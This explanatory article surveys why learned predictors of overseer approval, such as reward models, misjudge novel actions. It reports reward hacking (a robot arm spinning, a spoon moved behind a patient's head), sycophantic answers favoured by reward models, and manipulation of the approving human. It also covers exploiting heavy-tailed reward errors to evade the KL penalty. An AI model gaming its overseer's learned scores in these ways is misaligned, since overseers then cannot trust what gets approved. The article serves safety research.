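# How learned predictors of overseer approval fail on novel actions

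## What is an approval predictor, and when is an action new to it?

An approval predictor is a computer model that estimates how an overseer, the person or group whose judgement counts, would rate a proposed action. Developers fit the model to the overseer's ratings of some actions, then use it on actions that nobody has rated. Companies that train chatbots routinely use approval predictors for text, called reward models, to score candidate answers.

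An approval predictor will sometimes have to score actions unlike any of the rated actions it was trained on. Its scores for those actions are guesses, which matters most when predicted approval alone decides what the machine does.

### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a design in 2014, in an essay now online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital is a website that hosts his early essays). He calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action and $r^*(s,a)$ for Hugh's considered rating, and the rule of this approval-directed agent is

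$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that maximises } \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(s,a)\,].$$

Christiano proposes asking a system that can answer questions in ordinary English what score Hugh would give the action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide how good the action is. That score, $r^*$, may differ from Hugh's first reaction or a rating he gave in a hurry.

Arthur can do no better than Hugh's judgement allows. In chess, it plays the move Hugh would rate highest, which may not be the best move. Christiano accepts this limit partly because he expects such an agent to "fail gracefully" when something in it is slightly wrong. He hopes to raise the limit by letting the hypothetical Hugh use assistants, hindsight and powerful computers.

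The ratings also have to reflect the stakes, because Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends a heavy penalty for wrongly driving and a light one for needless caution. For example, Hugh could give 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 to crossing a sound one, 0.995 to stopping before a sound one, and 1 to stopping before a bad one. With the same 1% estimate, stopping then has an expected rating just above 0.995, while driving still has 0.99, so Arthur stops.

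### Why a model stands in for Hugh

Hugh never rates most of these actions. Christiano pictures him on the beach, since automation would save him little work if he had to think for hours about each step. In a later and more detailed design, Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the system carries out 99% of the actions that its learning algorithm proposes without review. In the remaining 1%, a human operator scores the proposed action only if another algorithm challenges it. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a scheme that consults a human about once in 100,000 cases.

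Christiano considered several ways to supply the missing ratings. One is the question-answering system above. Another is a module that assigns probabilities to mathematically precise statements, which would require somebody to define Hugh's approval as an algorithm. The last is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the label of a new case. He wrote that he felt "less comfortable with this case", and that he would not want to use it when the stakes were high. This is probably because labelled examples establish what "Hugh's approval" means only for the cases they cover, while an English question or a formal definition gives it a meaning before Arthur meets a new action.

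Christiano nevertheless came to prefer supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples. He chooses it in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* because it turned a speculative proposal into something programmers could build immediately.

Abram Demski (2018) argues in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that an agent that maximises the approval it will eventually receive has a reason to manipulate the human who gives it. An approval-directed agent instead scores each action by how the human evaluates that action now, so a plan to manipulate the human scores badly because the human would object to it. But the score comes from a model, so Demski asks "how do we trust the learned model of human evaluation itself".

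Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, restated the problem in March 2026. A person considers several plans a second, and an AI workforce large enough to matter would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations. Human raters could not supply that many, so a learned substitute would have to. Byrnes then asks what happens when the substitute's evaluations are wrong, and says he has no solution.

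### Learning ratings from examples

Supervised learning starts from training data, a collection of inputs paired with labels. Here each input describes a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and its label is the overseer's rating. The model is a function $\hat r(s,a)$ that predicts this rating using adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all current AI systems use neural networks, which apply their parameters in layers of simple calculations. A large network has billions of parameters. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

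The loss depends on the form of the ratings, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, lay out in a survey. For numerical scores $y_i$ a typical choice is the mean squared error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat r(s_i,a_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

When the labels are yes or no, the model is a classifier that outputs a probability of approval. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to the wrong label approaches 1.

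Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe a reward model as a network, typically built from an existing language model, that predicts a single number for the quality of a response to a prompt. Raters see two responses and pick the better one, which people find easier than giving marks. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability that raters prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

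$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))}} .$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training pushes the preferred response's score above its rival's.

Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A terrible response can therefore score 7 if the alternatives were worse. An agent can learn from comparisons which of two actions the overseer would like better, but not whether the overseer would accept either. To predict acceptance, developers need ratings on an absolute scale or a comparison with an option whose acceptability is known, such as doing nothing.

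Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N, a language model generates N candidate answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest, which is Arthur's rule applied to a list of N actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and training shifts its behaviour (its "policy") towards those that score well. An early software release, OpenAI's *gathering human feedback*, described its "reward predictor" in Christiano's terms, as a component that learns which of an agent's possible actions a human would approve of.

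Training data comes from a particular process, with certain users and tasks over a certain period. The distribution is the pattern of what that process tends to produce, and an input is out-of-distribution if it would rarely or never be produced. Generalisation means performance on inputs that were absent from training, and it is usually harder for out-of-distribution inputs. An agent can also move outside the distribution through its own behaviour. DeepMind (2017) used human feedback to teach programs new behaviours, such as doing a backflip or driving alongside another car in the racing game Enduro. If the humans stopped giving feedback early in training, the program kept exploring and the set-up became prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not want.

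Christiano argues in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* that a predictor depends less on rated examples because it can also learn from everything else people do. A few ratings might be enough to confirm that the overseer approves of actions leading to outcomes he wants, and the predictor would learn what those outcomes are by observing human behaviour across many settings. For example, a model trained on much of the internet needs few ratings, if any, to predict that a homeowner objects to arson.

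Demski's essay gives a reason for caution. Suppose people label situations as bridge-building or not, and a system looks for the rule behind the labels. The rule "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" fits the data at least as well as the intended rule, and no further example can refute it, because it matches any label people give. A predictor with broad knowledge could learn the intended rule, but a small training loss doesn't prove that it did.

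### Form, effects and context

An action is novel here if it differs in form, consequences or context from every action the overseer rated in training. For a household assistant, those might be a few hundred actions rated by its owner.

Sometimes an action is new only in form. Suppose the owner has approved many restaurant bookings by telephone, and the assistant now proposes to book the usual table, at the usual hour and price, through a messaging app in Portuguese. Razin and colleagues study the textual version of this, which they call a token-level shift (a token is a word or a piece of one), where a response has the same meaning as familiar ones but different wording. They trained two types of reward model on the same data and tested them on paraphrased and translated responses. One type computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. The other computes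 its score from the probability that a language model assigns to the exact words, and it was usually less accurate on the reworded responses. Raising its score for one response can even lower its score for another with the same meaning. How novel a change of wording is therefore depends partly on how engineers built the predictor. The loss of accuracy can be small. Liu and colleagues report an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which translating the prompts lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.29%.

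An action can also look familiar but do something new. Suppose the owner has approved dozens of cancellations of unused subscriptions. Cancelling the home insurance takes the same button on the same billing page, but it would leave the home uninsured. In Demski's example, a network has learned to recognise a successfully built bridge from camera images, and it would also classify a video of bridge-building played in front of the camera as a success. Trainers can add examples with television sets, labelled as failures, but they cannot list every such trick ahead of time, especially when the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

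An action can also be new when the owner has approved it before, word for word, but in circumstances that gave it a different meaning. Suppose the assistant reads the day's appointments aloud at breakfast every morning, and today's list includes a surprise party for someone at the table. A predictor can distinguish this case only if its input records who is in the room. Otherwise, reading the list with the guest present is the same input as reading it with the guest absent, and both must receive the same score, however well the predictor is trained.

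Machine-learning researchers usually sort these cases differently. Liu and colleagues distinguish responses from an unfamiliar language model, questions of unfamiliar difficulty or format, and unfamiliar subject areas. These categories are based on where the data came from, which is easy to record, but they don't match the distinctions above. For example, a response from an unfamiliar model may be new only in style, or it may contain a harmful step of a kind nobody has rated.

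### The predictor's error and the overseer's

A bad action can get through because the predictor misjudged the overseer or because the overseer misjudged the action. If $g$ is how good the action really is, on the same scale as the ratings, then

$$\hat r - g = (\hat r - r^*) + (r^* - g).$$

The first bracket is the predictor's error and the second is the overseer's.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction in *MONA* (2025). They study a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, an aim they compare to Christiano's. In their terms, reward hacking comes from a badly specified reward and can happen even when generalisation is perfect, while overfitting comes from a failure to generalise. Sycophancy is one of their examples of reward hacking. If raters favour chatbot answers that agree with them, a reward model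 that learns this preference has predicted its raters correctly. An overseer can also underrate a good action. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer might well have given it a low mark, and a predictor that forecast that mark would have been correct.

To isolate the predictor's error, I assume from here on that the overseer would judge the action well if shown it and given time. Christiano argues that this assumption is weaker than it seems, because the overseer needs to know only what the AI system knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the system's evidence. He still lists demanding conditions for advanced systems. The system must be able to explain its proposals, the overseer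 (with AI assistants) must be able to assess the explanations, and the process must withstand manipulation, including actions designed so that merely viewing them distorts the overseer's judgement. These conditions may well fail for a superhuman strategist, but they hold easily in the home insurance example, since almost any owner who saw what the button cancelled would say no.

### Four outcomes

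Turning a numerical rating into a decision to approve or reject an action requires a threshold. A natural choice is the rating of doing nothing, so an action is approved if its rating is higher. The predictor and the overseer can then agree or disagree in four ways.

| | Overseer would approve | Overseer would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor approves | Correct approval: the assistant books the table through the app | False approval: it cancels the home insurance |
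| Predictor rejects | False refusal: it drops the booking because the messages are in Portuguese | Correct refusal: it leaves the insurance alone |

The agent acts on a false approval only if no other available action scores higher. After a false refusal, the agent takes another action or abstains, which means it declines to act or asks the overseer. The size of a prediction error doesn't determine whether the verdict is wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, a prediction of 0.9 for an action whose true value is 0.6 is still a correct approval, while a prediction of 0.51 for an action whose true value is 0.49 is a false approval. Engineers often write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these terms are ambiguous because a false approval is a false negative for a filter that flags harm and a false positive for a filter that grants permission.

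Percentages also need care, because the same false approvals can be reported as a share of different totals. Suppose an overseer would reject 20 of 1,000 novel actions, and a predictor approves 5 of those 20 along with 900 of the other 980. The predictor has approved 25% of the actions the overseer would reject, but false approvals make up only about 0.6% of its approvals. Both figures are correct, and a developer could honestly publish either one.

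Optimistic extrapolation means that predicted approval exceeds actual approval on average over some set of novel actions, so that $\hat r - r^*$ has a positive mean over that set. The definition has to specify the set, which may contain every novel action that could come up or only the ones the agent chooses. A predictor with no bias over the larger set can still have a large bias over the smaller set.

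## What does a neural network predict for an action unlike its training data?

A neural network returns a prediction for any input it can accept, however unusual. Training only corrects its predictions on the training examples, so its prediction for a very different action is a side effect of the network's design and what it learned from those examples. Researchers have found some regularities in these predictions. A network may predict something close to its average training label, continue a trend from the edge of its training data, or respond to a feature that accompanied approval in the training data without causing it. Any of these can make predicted approval too high or too low.

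### Falling back on a constant

Machine-learning researchers long expected networks to be erratic and overconfident on out-of-distribution inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often drift towards a single value instead as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises average training loss when the network ignores its input:

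$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(c,\,y_i).$$

The constant depends on the loss $L$. With mean squared error, it is the average training label. With cross-entropy, it is the share of each label in the training data, so a classifier that learned from 970 approvals and 30 rejections would fall back on a 97% probability of approval. The third loss tested trains networks to predict a margin of error as well as a best estimate. Its constant is the average label with a wide margin, and the networks did predict wider margins for stranger inputs. This counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

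The experiments covered eight datasets, mostly of images, and two families of network, including a small transformer (the design behind today's language models). The unusual inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of objects, and skin images from patients in a different country. To measure how unusual each test set was, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The better the classifier did, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant. The evidence from text is weaker because it comes from one set of Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone probably moved the predictions towards the constant.

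Each layer of a network has weights, which multiply the signal from the layer below, and biases, which the layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues found that the later layers respond strongly only to a few patterns of signal, which are common for training inputs. An unusual input produces signals that only partly match these patterns, so the signals get weaker with each layer until the biases supply most of the output. When the researchers calculated what the last layers would output for a signal of zero, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

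They also proved parts of this for a simplified type of deep network, in which the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the overall label mix only if those examples have the same mix as the rest. This might not be true of approval data, where rejections could easily be more common near the boundary.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row. Such a model normally gives more weight to the rows most relevant to the new one. If the new row is so remote that no row in the table is more relevant than the others, the model averages over the table the same way for every such row. All sufficiently remote rows therefore get the same prediction, which is right only for those that happen to have that label.

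Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They altered images of handwritten digits with small changes calculated to mislead the network. The altered images were further from the training data than the originals, but the predictions moved away from the constant. The network's internal signals had grown stronger, probably because the changes aligned the images with its weights. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions could have a similar effect.

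The other exception, which involved no adversary, came from a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. It reverted to the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven skin texture as wrinkles. So a very unusual input can still contain something that the network responds to strongly.

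### What the constant leads an agent to do

Suppose an agent earns 1 for an action that the overseer approves, loses 4 for one that the overseer rejects, and gets 0 for abstaining. If the predicted probability of approval is $p$, acting has an expected payoff of

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

so the agent acts when $p$ exceeds 0.8.

Suppose that a proposed action is so novel that the predictor has no information about it and returns the share of approvals in its training data. If the overseer approved 97% of the training actions, a realistic rate for people supervising coding agents, the expected payoff is 0.85 and the agent acts. If the overseer approved 50%, the expected payoff of the same action is −1.5 and the agent abstains.

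The figure of 0.85 is correct only if the overseer would approve 97% of novel actions too. If the true share is 60%, acting on all of them has an average value of −1, and predicted approval is on average 37 percentage points too high. If the true share is 99%, predicted approval is slightly too low. Overseers mostly rate actions proposed by a fairly competent agent. Actions very different from these are probably worse on average, so a predictor that reverts to the base rate will often be too optimistic. But if a developer fills the training set with bad actions to teach the predictor what to reject, the predictor could easily be too pessimistic instead.

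Kang and colleagues used reversion to produce caution. Their task was selective classification, in which a program either labels an image or abstains, with the same payoffs of 1, −4 and 0. They trained one network in the standard way, with cross-entropy, to predict which class is correct. Abstaining is never the correct class, so this network has no tendency to abstain when it reverts to the constant. They trained another, with mean squared error, to predict the payoff of each option. One of their datasets has ten classes, so choosing any given class is right about one time in ten and pays on average

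$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

Abstaining always pays 0, so a payoff predictor that falls back on these averages abstains.

This worked on all four datasets tested. The two networks earned similar payoffs on familiar images. As the images became more unusual, the payoff predictor abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the standard classifier, which almost never abstained. The researchers also built an idealised version that used the unusual images themselves to decide when to abstain. It beat the payoff predictor, but by a small margin compared with the payoff predictor's lead over the standard classifier. They presented the payoff predictor as evidence that the choice of training objective matters, not as the best available method.

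Reversion makes an approval-directed agent trained to predict payoffs cautious only if the training data contain enough rejected actions, or large enough penalties for them, to make the average payoff of acting negative. The average here is −3.5 because the data cover every possible answer to each image, and nine in ten are wrong. If the data instead recorded the choices of a program that was right 97% of the time, the average payoff would be 0.85, and the network would default to answering.

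### Which examples set the constant in a language model?

Most reward models start as language models, which learn a great deal from text before they are fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) to predict ratings. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, for an unfamiliar input, such a model predicts the typical label of the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Where the model has relevant knowledge, fine-tuning can teach it to use that knowledge. Where it has none, it can still reduce its loss by predicting whatever label such examples usually have, and it continues to do this for unfamiliar inputs after training.

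Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, to predict whether answers to quiz questions were correct. In both versions of the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first version rose towards 1 (correct), and those of the model trained on the second fell towards 0 (wrong).

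The overall approval rate can therefore be a poor guide to what a reward model will predict. Suppose an overseer rates 1,000 actions and approves 970. The underlying language model has relevant knowledge about 960 of the actions, and the overseer approves 950 of those and 20 of the other 40. If Kang, Wallace and colleagues are right, the reward model should fall back on about 50% for unfamiliar actions, the rate among those 40, even though the overall approval rate is 97%. With the payoffs above, a 50% prediction means abstaining.

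They also trained two reward models to score the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries. One learned from text written by another language model, GPT-3.5, which included accurate statements about facts Llama 2 had not learned. This reward model vastly overestimated the accuracy of texts on unfamiliar subjects. The other learned from text written by Llama 2, which tends to be wrong about subjects it has learned little about, so unfamiliar subjects usually had low scores in the training data. This "conservative" reward model did not overestimate accuracy.

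The researchers then used each reward model to train a text generator. The generator trained with the conservative reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were true and plot summaries in which 80% were, compared with 53% and 54% for the other generator. This is fairly direct evidence that developers can choose the direction of the error. But the experiment tested factual claims and used a small, old model, and an overseer's view of an action depends on much more than whether a statement is true.

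When a reward model learns from comparisons, its training data don't determine the constant at all, because only differences between scores affect the loss. The model might therefore give a novel response a score that is high or low relative to those of familiar responses.

If such a model reverted completely, it would give all novel responses the same score and could pick the better of two only half the time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that a reward model's accuracy was 75.91% on pairs of responses that resembled its preference data, and 58.10% on pairs containing word choices that the data did not support. Partial reversion could explain this drop toward 50%, but so could scores that were wrong in no particular direction. We can't tell from accuracy whether the scores were too high.

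### Continuing a trend

Some networks continue a trend instead of reverting. Much of the theory concerns networks built with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The graph of such a network's output is made of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper, and the outermost pieces extend forever.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments, this often happened close to the training data. These linear predictions are correct if the true relationship is also linear and the training data cover every direction. The networks failed on most curved relationships, including quadratics and square roots.

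An approval predictor that extends a trend beyond its training data can easily overestimate approval. Suppose the owner of a household assistant likes a room at 21°C and would rate a temperature $T$ at $1-(T-21)^2/100$. The assistant has tried temperatures from 14 to 20°C, and at 20°C the rating is still rising by 0.02 per degree. A network that extends the trend in a straight line from there predicts a rating of 1.19 at 30°C, but the owner would give 0.19. If the data extend to 24°C, where the rating is falling by 0.06 per degree, the prediction for 30°C drops to 0.55, which is still much too high.

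The error is positive both times because the ratings bend downwards, as they do when something is good in moderation and increasingly bad in excess. A straight line continued from the edge of the data therefore runs above the ratings. It would run below them if they bent upwards.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. At $x=200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. The network used GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that is common in language models, so the straight-line behaviour is not limited to ReLU.

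A classifier that continues its trends far beyond the training data becomes extremely confident. A network that sorts actions into "approve" and "reject" computes a score for each and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Far from the data, both scores follow straight lines, usually with different slopes, so the difference keeps growing and the probability approaches 0 or 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in almost every direction. The confident prediction could be either approval or rejection, depending on which score has the greater slope.

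These results are compatible with reversion to a constant partly because the theorem of Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can grow without limit. A pixel has a maximum brightness, and a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The design of the network also matters. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer norm, an operation that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, is enough to keep the expected prediction within a fixed bound for any input. The paper's experiments with ordinary networks agreed. For example, when networks were trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, those with layer norm explained about 50% of the variation in the quantity they were predicting, and the network without it explained 31%.

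Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. The guarantee also depends on the training process, because a network with layer norm can have parameters that fit the training data perfectly and still produce unbounded outputs.

Rocha and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks with few inputs, no normalisation and no cap on the output, and to revert to a constant in large networks that have such limits. An approval predictor built on a language model is therefore more likely to revert to a constant, while a small network whose inputs are a few raw quantities, such as a price or the speed of a robot's arm, is more likely to continue trends.

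They add that reversion may be the more dangerous of the two, because a plausible constant is less suspicious than an absurdly large number. This seems right for approval, since a score of 1.19 on a scale that ends at 1 is obviously wrong, while a predicted 97% probability of approval looks like the prediction for any safe action.

### Features that accompanied approval

A novel action usually shares some features with the rated actions. If one of those features correlated with approval in training, the predictor may give the novel action a high score even if that feature was not the reason for the approval.

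Tien, He and colleagues give the clearest demonstration in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained one reward model for each of three simulated robot tasks, each model on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. All three models were accurate on new comparisons of the same kind. For each task, the researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

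| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | What the robot did to maximise the learned reward | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | Folded its arm and spun it very fast | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | Moved the spoon towards the head, and even behind it | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | Swung the end of its arm in circles near the itch | 1% | 97% |

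In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the model learned to use the signed difference between their positions, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head. From the front, the two measures give the same ranking, so more examples of ordinary feeding would not have exposed the mistake. Xu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in image recognition. If every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, no photo separates the animal from the sand.

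In the reaching task, the model extrapolated a trend in a misleading feature, arm speed. Faster movements in the training data tended to have slightly higher true reward, so the model learned a slightly positive effect of speed. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but a spinning arm moves far faster than almost anything in the data, which made the effect large. On average, the learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning robot and 3.4 for the competent robot, while the true reward was −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

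Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's speed, greatly improved performance at reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position. Training in these experiments searched for behaviour with a high learned reward, so the results show how bad the errors can get, not how common they are among novel actions. The reaching model correctly gave a low score to an arm that folded up without spinning.

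Reward models for text pick up misleading features too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches preference data for surface cues that predict which response is preferred. In the safety questions of RewardBench2, a widely used test set for reward models, an apologetic refusal predicted the preferred response with 100% precision. A reward model trained on similar data could do well by detecting apologies, without assessing whether the request was harmful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

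Correcting a reward model's reliance on one misleading feature may just increase its reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several such features at once, and that these features are correlated. If developers penalise length, for example, a chatbot trained with the reward model may become more flattering or more confident instead.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art, by adding a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each model could judge correctly without it. The models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Such a preference is a false approval if the overseer would have wanted the truth.

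The same models also erred in the other direction, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. An agent that relied on such a model could reject an honest, tentative answer that its overseer would have approved.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length by padding correct answers to school mathematics problems to more than twice their original length and comparing them with wrong answers. The oldest model was much more likely to prefer a correct answer after padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Neural networks therefore do not always overrate novel inputs. Even for a single well-known feature, the direction of the error varied with the training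 data the developers chose.

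## Why does picking the highest-rated action favour over-rated ones?

An approval predictor can be right on average and still overrate most of the actions its agent takes. Some of its scores are too high and some too low, and an agent that takes the highest-scoring action tends to pick one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

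### Taking the maximum of unbiased guesses

Suppose each score equals the overseer's considered rating plus an error that averages zero. Let $k$ be the action with the highest score and $b$ the action the overseer would really rate highest. Then

$$\hat r_k - r^*_k \;\ge\; \hat r_k - r^*_b \;\ge\; \hat r_b - r^*_b .$$

The first step holds because $b$ has the highest true rating, and the second because $k$ has the highest score. The overseer's ratings alone determine which action is $b$, so the error in $b$'s score averages zero, like any other action's. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, and the overestimate on the left averages at least zero. This proof comes from Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. In practice, the average overestimate is above zero whenever errors can change which action wins.

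In a simple case, all $N$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one error is below $x$, the chance that all $N$ are below $x$ is $F(x)^N$. A single error is less than one standard deviation above zero 84% of the time. With ten actions, all ten errors are below that mark only 18% of the time, so the highest-rated action's score is too high by more than one standard deviation 82% of the time.

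| Number of equally good actions | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler calculated the values for up to 10 actions, and Gwern gives the value for 100 in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The last value comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The overestimate grows slowly, roughly doubling between 10 actions and 1,000. But if the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best-scoring of 100 actions that all deserve 0.4 will score about 0.65 on average, which is high enough to be wrongly approved if the threshold is 0.5.

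The overestimate is largest when the actions are equally good. When one action is much better than the rest, it usually gets the highest rating because of its true value, and its own error averages zero. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the overestimate shrinks more slowly with spacing than they had first reported. At a spacing of one standard deviation, it averages 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of three, it averages 0.07.

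The errors also have to differ between actions. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, the higher the two scores is too high 75% of the time, and its average error is half a point upward. If the two errors are always the same, the winning score is equally likely to be too high or too low, and its average error is zero. Overrating every action by the same amount doesn't change which action scores highest, though it can still push an action over a fixed threshold.

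The statistician Andrew Gelman emphasises in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in the estimate of how well things will go. The top-scoring action is still the best bet when every score is equally reliable, but it may not be when some scores are less reliable than others.

### Why novel actions win

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 actions that are all truly worth 0. Ninety are familiar, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other ten are novel, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1.0. A novel action gets the highest score about 97% of the time.

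The best of the 90 familiar scores averages about 0.49. Each novel action has a 31% chance of scoring above that, so the chance that all ten score below it is $0.69^{10}$, or about 2.4%. Allowing for variation in the best familiar score raises that chance to a little under 3%. The chosen action is overrated by about 1.54 on average, compared with 0.49 if the agent had considered only the familiar actions.

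The agent can pick a novel action even if the novel actions are worse. If each one is truly worth −1, a point below every familiar action, the agent still picks one about half the time, so it loses about half a point per decision, on average, by considering them.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal found the same pattern in a simulation where the true values varied. An evaluator ranked 30 imaginary charities. Half were "speculative", which meant the errors in their estimates were four times as large as the others', although they were no better on average. The top-ranked charity was speculative 93% of the time, and usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the top-ranked charity.

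Approval predictors probably make larger errors on novel actions, since reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar responses. But the 97% figure also requires the scores of novel actions to vary widely. A predictor that gave every novel action the same score could be badly wrong about all of them without favouring the ones it was most wrong about.

### When a few errors are enormous

When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a very high score is still good evidence of a good action. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because extreme errors are then far more common. Formally, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being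 a good measure once people make it a target.

For example, suppose half of all actions are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the agent accepts only actions that score above some cut-off. At a cut-off of 3, a good action passes only if its error is above 2, and a worthless one only if its error is above 3. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, a good action is about 17 times as likely to pass as a worthless one, so 94% of accepted actions are good. Raising the cut-off to 5 increases this to 99%.

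Now suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with the chance of an error above $x$ proportional to $1/x^2$. At a cut-off of 3, a good action is only 2.25 times as likely to pass as a bad one, and 69% of accepted actions are good. The share drops to 61% at a cut-off of 5 and 51% at 50, which is hardly better than picking at random. Almost any action that scores above 50 has a huge error, and an action worth 1 needs nearly as large an error to reach that score as one worth 0.

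Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The average true value of accepted actions grows without limit as the cut-off rises, provided that errors are sufficiently light-tailed and there is no upper limit on how good an action can be. If errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, it falls back to the average over all actions. Both proofs assume that an action's error is independent of its true value, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. This assumption is doubtful for approval too, because an action's novelty can affect both its value and the size of the error.

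Heavy tails also weaken the penalty that developers usually apply to stop a language model straying too far from its original behaviour when they train it against a reward model. This penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. If the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty by occasionally producing an enormously overrated output. The researchers prove that such behaviour is possible, but they don't expect ordinary training to find it every time.

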